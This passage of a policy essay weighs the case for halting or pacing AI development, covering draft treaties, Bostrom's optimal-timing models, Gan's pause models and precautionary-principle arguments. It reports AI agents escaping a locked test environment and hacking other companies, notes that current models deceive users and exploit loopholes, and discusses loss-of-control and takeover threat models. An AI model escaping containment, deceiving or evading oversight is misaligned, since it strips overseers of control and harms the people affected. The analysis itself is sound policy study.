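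Barnett also thought a long ban would become harder to enforce. The price of computation had halved every two or three years since 1945, and better training methods were reducing the amount needed even faster. Small groups would eventually afford a dangerous system, so governments would have to monitor ordinary computers and suppress research. He suspected this would take a global police state, though he called that conclusion uncertain. During the ban, people would also go without the cures that AI might have produced and remain exposed to other causes of extinction.

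His 10 to 50 percent is a personal estimate, and his historical examples show only that some moratoriums end and others don't. He was much less sure that a brief pause would do harm. His point about proof is stronger, because the institute wanted safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" and nobody had a test that could establish it.

### A legal duty to act

The law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to act against the risk that AI will cause human extinction. States have written precaution into treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and pollution, so they treat it as a general principle of international law. They think the alarm of many AI experts is enough to meet the Rio declaration's threshold of "serious or irreversible damage". International judges have also linked precaution to a state's duty of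 due diligence, which applies once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". People could then enforce the duty through human rights courts by appealing to the right to life.

The first step is disputed, since a World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. The duty is also a duty to regulate, which a state might meet without halting AI. Druzin and colleagues would go further and keep AI products off the market until their developers fully understood the possible harm. Their proposal is close to the strictest clause of the World Charter for Nature, and they concede that shifting the burden of proof this way does not yet have enough international support.

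They discuss costs mainly in reply to critics such as the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that AI's benefits are certain while the extinction risk is speculative. They answer that the Rio declaration requires precautions to be cost-effective, which is different from passing a cost-benefit test. Suppose two treaties would each halve the chance of extinction, one for $1 trillion and the other for $3 trillion. A government could use cost-effectiveness to choose the cheaper treaty, but not to decide whether halving the chance is worth $1 trillion, or worth the deaths of patients who would have to wait longer for a cure.

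Druzin and colleagues also appeal to Sunstein's support for precaution against catastrophic risks. That support justifies some action, but Sunstein also wanted officials to ask whether the precaution could be catastrophic too. Critics who fear that a halt would start a war, or leave AI to the most reckless states, are raising that question, and choosing the least burdensome form of halt does not answer it.

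### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second appeal, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that its supporters included people as different as Hinton, a pioneer of AI, and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives two conditions for lifting the prohibition: broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and strong public support.

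This prohibition would stop less at first than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, because companies could still train systems stronger than any existing one, as long as they stayed short of superintelligence. But it has no end date, so it might last much longer. Its supporters disagreed about how to describe it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause sought in 2023. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are defensible, because the prohibition would last until the two conditions were met, and nobody knows how long that would take.

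A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much more detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of floating-point operations (individual calculations by a computer) used to train any new system.

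| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Unrestricted |

The upper limit on training is about a quarter of the computation that developers had already used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Inspectors would track down AI chips, and owners would have to keep any group of chips worth roughly $500,000 or more in monitored buildings.

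The coalition would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. If that continued, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, so its developers would no longer need approval. Barnett had described this enforcement problem, and the draft would address it by stopping the research that causes it.

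The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include a field of safety research with years of proven success, and a single, internationally monitored project to build more advanced AI. The researchers admit that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, hurt financial markets, give up America's lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 percent chance of extinction is intolerable, and that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more dangerously than inspections would.

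Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to halt until the danger is closer, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. Once someone has trained such a system, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Delay also lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret data centres. These are good reasons to prepare the inspections early, but weaker reasons to start a halt of several decades now, because a long halt also gives states time to cheat, and the researchers concede that leaders might one day have to choose between a secret project and an open one.

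### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who had spent much of his career warning about human extinction, makes the most developed case against a long halt in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

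His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and counts only the years of life that people now alive can expect. Without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching adds to life expectancy when

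(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even chance would be 33 percent, still far above the 10 percent that Scher and colleagues call intolerable, but low enough that many people who worry about AI would refuse the operation.

The choice between now and never is artificial, since people could also wait for AI to become safer. In Bostrom's second model, safety work reduces the chance of failure by a constant proportion each year while people go on dying of other causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His solution for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the chance of failure has fallen to

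(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Above that level, another month of safety work saves more expected life than the deaths during that month take away. If the chance of failure starts at 50 percent, the formula gives these results.

| Yearly reduction in the chance of failure | Launch when it reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

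The wait is short when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon finished, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. In the first row, people accept a 50 percent chance that everyone dies.

The model probably overstates the harm of waiting, though. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent would mean 200 million deaths in the first year among the world's eight billion people. At 170,000 deaths a day, the actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8 percent, since many people are young and will not die for decades. With that rate and a 10 percent yearly reduction, the launch point falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. It would rise again as the present population aged, but the lower death rate in the early years still favors a longer wait.

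### A brief pause near the end

Bostrom adds that the best wait is usually longer if distant years count for less than near ones, or if people are reluctant to gamble a life of ordinary length on a very long one. It is shorter if life would be better after the launch, or if the worst off get priority, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. An effective treatment for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would allow much longer delays.

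The most important change is to let the speed of safety work vary. Before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with the work. Bostrom assumes that progress will then be very rapid for some weeks or months and fast for about another year, before returns diminish. He sums up the best plan under these assumptions as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many cases it is best to build AGI sooner than developers otherwise would, and the best plan usually includes a pause of months or a few years before they deploy it widely.

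In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The chance of failure could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely at first, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut it by a fifth. People then do better by launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing than by fixing a launch date in advance. Waiting for test results therefore has quasi-option value. But the tests are crude and usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

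The case for a late pause therefore assumes that researchers will make unusually fast progress with a finished AGI and that the system will stay under control while they study it. Scher and colleagues reject the second assumption and argue that a halt has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system, because early AGI may be neither well-intentioned nor controllable. Bostrom's model counts deaths from a failed launch but doesn't include a separate probability that the system escapes during the pause. Adding one would make the late pause less attractive and might favour stopping earlier.

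Bostrom also lists ways a real pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, or exempt the military and push development into secret programmes. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so capabilities would jump when it ended. He worries least about a pause in which a leading company uses its head start for extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. An international prohibition could prevent some cheating, but he thinks it would be the hardest kind of pause to lift. These dangers are plausible, but he doesn't estimate their probabilities.

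### What the surgery model leaves out

Bostrom says he considers only people who are already alive, and counting future people could reverse the answer. Suppose a ten-year wait would lower the chance of extinction from 20 to 18 percent. Someone alive today has an 80 percent chance of surviving an immediate launch. At current death rates, their chance of living another ten years and then surviving the launch is about 76 percent, so waiting lowers their chance of survival. Future generations lose nothing by the wait, and their chance of existing rises from 80 to 82 percent. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that concern for future people could in theory justify very long delays.

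In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes this his first complaint. He adds that the model measures how long and how well people live but largely ignores what they want. Many care about their descendants and about humanity, and he guesses that most would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. A patient may turn down an operation that a doctor's calculation favours. Häggström therefore thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, since requiring that would amount to a complete ban.

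Bostrom has told critics that he wouldn't endorse this perspective as the whole truth, and that he studied it as one component of a more plausible view. He also writes in the paper that it does not support any particular policy by itself. Häggström regards this as an evasion, because politicians may remember the surgery analogy and forget the qualifications. But a philosopher can reasonably work out what one moral view implies, and the result is useful to anyone who gives that view some weight. It shows that a long halt would do great harm to people now alive, but it can't show that this harm outweighs everything the model leaves out, including outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

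Consent is also less decisive than it seems, because a halt can be imposed without it too. A dying patient might say that nobody asked her before banning the research that could have saved her. Häggström can require consent for a launch but not for a halt only if he treats the launch as the departure from normal.

### Pacing instead of pausing

During 2026 some of the people building AI began to ask for restraint. In January Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still kept his distance from supporters of a halt, criticising "doomerism" and calls for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them (Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026). By June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), his company was proposing a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, new frontier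 models because it feared that AI systems would soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight.

In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it. Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

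They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one, though he would have gone somewhat further. The request is easier to defend than a halt against the charge that precautions are risky, because building the tools postpones no cures and a government that has them can still decide not to use them. The tools might make a halt more likely, though, and someone who shares Barnett's fears would count that against them.

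In September the proposals diverged. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that US lawmakers led by Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry. A permanent ban drops the possibility, which Scher and colleagues had kept, that safety research could one day justify going ahead. The same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities to give safety work time to catch up, but promised that "progress will still seem fast". He warned that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states.

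Amodei (2026) followed in November with proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers build and test their systems, and is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He opposes a general pause, but would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this wait as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors.

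Like Bostrom's late pause, the waiting period gives researchers time with a finished system before anyone takes the next step. But Bostrom would often hurry towards AGI and pause there, while Amodei would slow down along the way. Whether 60 to 90 days is long enough depends on what evaluators could discover in that time and whether a government would act on bad news. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

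### Two meanings of "no change"

A precautionary principle that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a change needs an agreed starting point. For AI there are two. On the *present-state baseline*, "no change" means capabilities stay where they are. On the *present-trend baseline*, it means they keep growing as they have been. Suppose continued development carries a 5 percent chance of extinction and would also produce a cure for a common cancer by 2035.

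| | Present state | Present trend |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 percent chance of extinction | A danger that developers add | A danger that a halt would remove |
| The cure | A benefit that developers add | Something a halt takes away |
| Who has to justify a change | Developers | Supporters of a halt |

Supporters of a halt usually take the present state of AI as their baseline. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to existing AI and treat anything more capable as a new danger. On that baseline, cures delayed by a halt are only a forgone benefit. Barnett's baseline is the present trend. He measures the delay from a ban against what would happen if governments left AI alone, and explicitly prefers a presumption in favour of innovation. He treats a halt as the intervention and the police powers needed to enforce it as a substitute risk.

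Bostrom uses both baselines. In his simple model, the alternative to superintelligence is a world where life expectancy stays as it is, and he insists that this world is not safe. When he later works out whether to speed up or slow down, he compares the best launch date with the default one. Using both doesn't affect his argument, because he compares the total results of each option. Changing the baseline changes how the cure and the danger are described, but not the difference between the two futures. The baseline matters only to people who think that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent it, or who want one side to carry the burden of proof.

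Appealing to the status quo can't settle the dispute over halting AI, because either choice would change something. Keeping capabilities constant would take inspections, limits on research and perhaps a treaty between rival powers, all large changes in how governments behave. Leaving the law alone would allow capabilities to change very quickly.

The present trend is also hard to define, because the pace of development is changing. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. A government that slowed development to its 2025 pace would be holding it back relative to the latest trend, restoring normal progress relative to the older trend, and still adding to the danger every year relative to the present state.

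## Irreversibility and catastrophe as baselines for an AI halt

The irreversibility and catastrophe baselines do not depend on what counts as "no change", because they select harms by kind. But they do not settle whether a halt itself risks the kind of loss it is meant to prevent.

### Permanent losses on both sides

Extinction is completely irreversible. Scher and colleagues distinguish it from most other dangers of AI, such as cyberattacks, new biological weapons and economic upheaval, which they think humanity could probably survive. If an AI system permanently took control from people, nobody could correct the mistake.

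But a halt causes permanent losses too. Someone who dies of cancer in the fifth year of a halt gains nothing when researchers find a cure in the tenth. If a single death qualifies as irreversible harm, the baseline counts against both building AI and halting it, just as it counted against both approving dangerous drugs and delaying good ones.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry had a narrower idea of irreversibility, concerned with decisions that take away later choices, and it separates the options better. Deaths during a halt are a terrible loss, but governments can still lift the halt the next day, whereas nobody can reverse course after extinction. In this sense a halt is irreversible only if governments never lift it, perhaps because no developer can meet the standard of proof or because the agencies enforcing it have become too powerful to abolish.

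The valley example shows how much this possibility matters. Developing the valley can stand for building more capable AI now, and preserving it can stand for a halt during which researchers find out whether such AI would be disastrous. If it would be, staying halted is worth 24 in the second period, which represents the disaster avoided. If it wouldn't be, governments lift the halt. With the same payoffs and odds as before, building is worth 20 and halting is worth 21.

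Now let q be the chance that governments never allow development again, whatever researchers find. In that case halting is worth only 16, like preserving the valley without a survey. Its expected value is therefore

(1 − q) × 21 + q × 16 = 21 − 5q.

Halting is therefore better than building only if q is below 20 percent.

The numbers are illustrative, and the threshold is very sensitive to them. If avoiding the disaster were worth 32 instead of 24, halting would be at least as good as building even if the ban were certain to be permanent. If it were worth 22, halting would at best be as good as building. The example still shows that a ban that might never end has a disadvantage that a temporary one lacks, and that this disadvantage can reverse the decision when the options are otherwise close. Barnett's 10 to 50 percent is not an estimate of q, because many of the long delays he had in mind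 would still end.

Building more capable AI is not a single irreversible step either. As long as developers control a model, they can switch it off if it misbehaves. If they could foresee the point of no return, option value would favour continuing until just before it. Scher and colleagues want development to stop much earlier because they think nobody can foresee that point.

### What researchers would learn during a halt

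The valley calculation assumes that researchers will certainly get their answer during the halt. Let L be the chance that they do, independently of whether the ban becomes permanent. Halting is then worth

16 + 5 × L × (1 − q).

With an 85 percent chance of learning and a 10 percent chance of a permanent ban, a halt is worth about 19.8, slightly less than building. If nothing is learned, a halt is worth 16, even if governments are sure to lift it.

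Researchers disagree about whether a halt would bring this learning. Fisher and Hanemann's oil company could learn what lay under the sea only by drilling, and Bostrom similarly expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished AGI to study. But today's models already deceive users and exploit loopholes in their instructions, so researchers have plenty to study without building stronger ones. A strict halt might hinder this work, because inspectors may find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable.

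The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models what a pause could achieve. The model runs from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of control. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

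Danger comes from two sources in this model. Every month that a capable system exists gives it another chance to escape control, and every advance produces a new system that nobody yet understands. A pause stops the advances but not the danger from systems that already exist. Meanwhile, safety researchers build up knowledge that makes all later systems less dangerous. The value of a short pause, per month, is

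m × A − w,

where m is the rate at which research reduces later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger of standing still. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). At the start, A is 1.386, which is the 75 percent chance, m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002. One month's pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. From month 15.9 onwards a pause with the usual amount of safety research does harm, because the existing system is already very dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

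A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power from capability research moved to safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 15 percent. Starting later does no better unless early lessons go out of date. If half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end, and stronger systems make their work three times as productive, the best time to begin is month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for pausing at once. This gives some support to Bostrom's preference for a late pause, but the gain from waiting is small.

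None of these figures is evidence that a pause would work. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause with ordinary effort would reduce the 75 percent to 40 percent, the level the AI Futures Project thought strict outside assessment of companies' risks might achieve. As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

If people learn nothing from research, slowing down can increase the chance of catastrophe. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power, instead of the usual half, raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous system. A complete 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and developers then pass through the most dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises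 the risk, because the system people keep running during the pause is too dangerous.

The benefit of an early pause without learning is strange to rely on, since it comes from a burst of speed at the end of the halt, which many people fear. This benefit appears in the model because Gan assumes that the danger of advancing rises only in proportion to speed. If danger rises faster than that, the burst could add more risk than it removes.

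Gan also calculates how much learning a government would need if it promised to keep the risk below about 5 percent a month across three companies. Before any safety work, the danger from the final system is 57 times that limit, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. If research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum rises to more than 34 months. Only 30 months are available if the government also promises that development will finish no more than a year late, so it could not keep both promises. Under deep uncertainty, it would have to make them without knowing whether it could keep them.

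### A halt that ends too soon

A halt can also fail because a rival breaks it. In a companion paper on two competing countries, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, keeps the main assumptions of the first model and adds a follower six months behind the leader. These are the resulting chances of catastrophe somewhere in the world:

| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
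| Both race | 80% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

A 12-month joint pause is hardly safer than a 12-month pause by the leader alone, but the leader can't pause for longer on its own without letting the follower overtake it. The low probabilities of catastrophe for longer joint pauses depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the final level, for instance because its AI can defend against the other country's. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent. So most of the benefit comes from what the winner does after the pause, which the model does not describe.

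Both countries would also have to keep to the agreement. Gan assumes that each prefers a joint pause to a race but would gain most by cheating undetected. If the follower secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has that long to detect the cheating and respond. Computing power grows during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after two years needs only 5.7 months. The shorter this window, the more both countries must spend on monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

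Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement. An agreement is also impossible at the original cost if the follower has as much computing power as the leader. Gan chose the values the countries place on winning and surviving, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The more reliable finding is that time runs out because computing power grows, so a treaty that stopped this growth would also remove the time limit. Controlling the chip supply therefore matters much more for the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues propose than for a one-year pause.

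A halt can fail because a rival breaks it or because nobody ever lifts it, and these failures call for opposite safeguards. Strong enforcement agencies make a breach less likely, but may make the halt more likely to become permanent. An automatic expiry date makes a permanent halt less likely but a breach more likely, since both countries could prepare to race on the day it ends.

### Gardiner's conditions applied to AI

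A precautionary principle that covers only catastrophes doesn't have to count every loss a halt would cause. But to justify a halt with Gardiner's restricted maximin rule, supporters have to show that all four of his conditions hold.

The odds must be unknown or very insecure, and the odds for AI easily meet this condition. Besides the 75 percent, Gan lists a forecasting group's 25 percent estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates cover different events and periods, but even allowing for that, they differ too much for anyone to calculate with them confidently.

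The danger must also be realistic. Scher and colleagues give reasons to take it seriously beyond the fact that nobody can rule it out. Developers train AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and can't reliably explain a system's choices or predict how it would act in a new situation. Existing systems misbehave despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. In a 2023 survey, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Extinction is still an inference from today's misbehaviour, and the mechanism is less well understood than how greenhouse gases warm the planet. But a test strict enough to exclude AI would also exclude many of the uncertain dangers that precaution is meant to address.

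Extinction clearly meets the condition that the rejected option could have an unacceptable outcome. Most disagreement is about Gardiner's remaining condition, that people care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show why people might disagree about this. In their analysis, a highly risk-averse planner tolerates very little risk of extinction, however much AI would increase economic growth, because extra wealth quickly loses its value for that planner. A less risk-averse planner tolerates much more risk. Suppose present life is worth 100 and extinction 0. If no amount of wealth could make life worth more than 105, nobody should accept more than about a 5 percent chance of extinction in exchange for wealth. If AI could make life worth 1,000, a chance of up to 90 percent would be acceptable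 on the same arithmetic.

Gardiner's condition fits the first of these views. People who live comfortably may well see little to gain from further wealth. But the possible gains from AI include years of life as well as money, which is why Bostrom's patients would accept such large risks. A woman with a fatal illness, for example, may care a great deal about living to see her children grow up. On Aldred's reading, the condition can still hold if extinction is so bad that no gain could make up for it. But Bostrom disputes that premise, at least for people who will soon die anyway.

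Gardiner's rule also needs a halt to guarantee an outcome that people can accept. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, object that real policies seldom offer such a guarantee. Rawls could stipulate two well-defined options, one with a tolerable worst case, because he was describing a thought experiment. A government that tries to cut emissions quickly may drive polluting industries abroad, or lose power to opponents who abandon the policy. The cuts may also carry their own catastrophic risks. Steigleder and colleagues conclude that weighing the risks on both sides is unavoidable. If a country halted AI, its researchers could likewise move abroad, or its next government could restart development in a hurry, so whether the worst case is tolerable depends on what the halt might cause.

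### War, tyranny and disease

War is the best-supported of these dangers. To make a halt effective, Scher and colleagues would enforce it in every country, first with export controls and sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting AI projects. A government that regards such a project as vital to its security might treat the disruption as an attack. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over suspected weapons programmes, so this danger has a precedent, whereas Manson's route from emission cuts to nuclear war is a chain of guesses. But the risk depends heavily on the target, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

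A race could also lead to war. If one power seemed close to building AI that could disable its rivals' weapons, a rival might strike first. The danger of war therefore counts against a halt only to the extent that the halt makes war more likely than a race would. If both leading powers want the halt, it could make war less likely.

The risk of tyranny is harder to assess. Inspectors who can search data centres and monitor researchers might one day serve a government that wants to stay in power permanently. Scher and colleagues think a race would concentrate power more dangerously. Their view is reasonable for a treaty that tracks large groups of specialised chips, but less convincing if inspectors eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, as Barnett feared.

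A halt might also leave the world exposed to a pandemic that more capable AI would have helped to stop. The mechanism is plausible, because AI can speed up vaccine design. But more capable AI could also help someone design the pathogen, and a halt would prevent both kinds of help. Unless there is reason to think the defensive help would be greater, these possibilities don't clearly count for or against a halt.

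### Longer exposure to other dangers

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue more generally, in *Existential Risk and Growth*, that standing still is dangerous. They call a danger *state risk* if it comes from living with existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, and *transition risk* if it comes from developing something new. State risk accumulates like the gambles that Taleb and colleagues describe. If it stayed at 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the yearly danger eventually falls towards zero. Progress may bring that about by improving defences and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. In one of their examples, where the danger is 0.1 percent a year, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about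 65 percent.

The argument is much weaker against a temporary halt. At the same risk of 0.1 percent a year, a complete standstill for 20 years would reduce humanity's chance of long-term survival by about 2 percent in relative terms, because people would spend 20 extra years at the present level of danger. But during an AI halt, biologists could still improve vaccines and diplomats could still negotiate arms treaties, so only the danger that more capable AI would have removed counts against the halt. Natural disasters add almost nothing to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than 1 in 43,000 over 20 years.

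Transition risk changes the answer. If living with existing technology is safe and only new inventions are dangerous, stopping for good is the safest choice of all. Merely slowing down has a less obvious effect. Suppose the yearly danger is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. The total danger of getting from one level of technology to another is then proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1).

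If ζ is 1, halving the speed halves the yearly danger but doubles the number of years, so the total danger stays the same. Halving the speed halves the total danger if ζ is 2 and doubles it if ζ is 0. Nobody knows the value of ζ for AI, but it could be above 1 if researchers who hurry miss warnings they would otherwise notice.

A newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), states the general conclusion more cautiously in its abstract, which says that the growth rate that minimises the risk of catastrophe is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage from the paper quoted in *Strategy* (2026), this rate may be finite when faster progress adds to transition risk, but it remains above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation in every field, but it doesn't establish the best speed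 for one unusually dangerous technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. It concerns equal acceleration across all fields, and they note that speeding up vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens might reduce the danger more than equal acceleration would. They also assume in much of the analysis that governments choose safety policies well. In their model, progress makes people safer largely because richer societies regulate dangerous technology more strictly, and an AI halt could be one such regulation.

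### How alike the two sides are

A precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes needs a threshold for harm and a standard of evidence, and how building AI compares with halting it depends on both. The table covers a halt that its supporters are willing to use force to maintain, on the assumption that a war over it could kill hundreds of millions of people but not everyone.

| Harm that counts | Evidence required | Counts against building | Counts against the halt | Result |
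|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million deaths | Plausible mechanism | Loss of control over AI | War between nuclear powers | No guidance |
| Extinction | Plausible mechanism | Loss of control over AI | Nothing | Halt favoured |
| Extinction | Past cases | Nothing | Nothing | No precaution required |

Someone who thinks the two sides are alike can point out that we understand nuclear war better than a takeover by AI. The weapons exist, two of them have destroyed cities, and governments have come close to using them again. Setting the threshold at extinction would exclude such a war from the comparison, although hundreds of millions of deaths would clearly be a catastrophe. Excluding tyranny is also hard to justify. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define an existential catastrophe as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, and a permanent tyranny might qualify. On this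 view, supporters of a halt have chosen the one threshold that includes the catastrophe they fear but not those their opponents fear.

The best reply is that people have more control over the dangers of a halt than over the dangers of continuing to build AI. For a halt to cause a nuclear war, some country has to refuse to join, others have to attack its data centres, and the conflict has to escalate. Leaders can back down at each of these points. They can also rule out military enforcement in advance, or require legislatures to renew the halt every few years. Such limits would remove much of the danger of war and tyranny while keeping some of the halt's benefit. Developers have no comparable way to remove the danger of losing control while they keep building, because they don't yet know how to make a superintelligent system safe. People could also end a halt that was going badly, which they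 couldn't do with a successful AI takeover.

This gives a good reason to treat the two sides differently when the leading powers agree on a halt, can verify it and have to renew it. The reason weakens as the halt becomes longer and more coercive. If a nuclear power refuses to join, the others can either let it keep developing AI, which may defeat the purpose of the halt, or try to stop it, which brings back the danger of war. A government facing that choice would have to compare how likely each catastrophe is, even if its estimates are poor.

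## Novelty and imposed risk as baselines for an AI halt

A government that has to compare catastrophes needs some idea of how likely each one is. With novelty or imposed risk as the baseline, this seems unnecessary, because dangers are sorted by where they come from. In the nuclear example, an official needed to know only that reactors were newer than coal plants, or that the government itself burned no coal. Sorting dangers this way is harder for AI, because a halt would also be new, and governments that enforced one would impose risks of their own.

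### What counts as new

More than a billion people already use AI, so the technology as a whole is no longer new. A system more capable than any existing one would be new, but how new it looks depends on what it is compared with. Nearly every model is a small step from one released a few months earlier, so a regulator who always makes that comparison will never find a model new enough to stop. If the regulator instead uses the models of early 2023 as the baseline, many models that people now use every day would count as new.

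American law dealt with the same problem by setting cut-off dates. Huber describes how the Food and Drug Administration exempted a group of food ingredients because scientists it polled in the late 1950s considered them safe. The law on toxic chemicals treated a chemical as old if it was in significant use before 1973. Such dates are easy to apply, but a chemical is not safer because it was in use before the cut-off.

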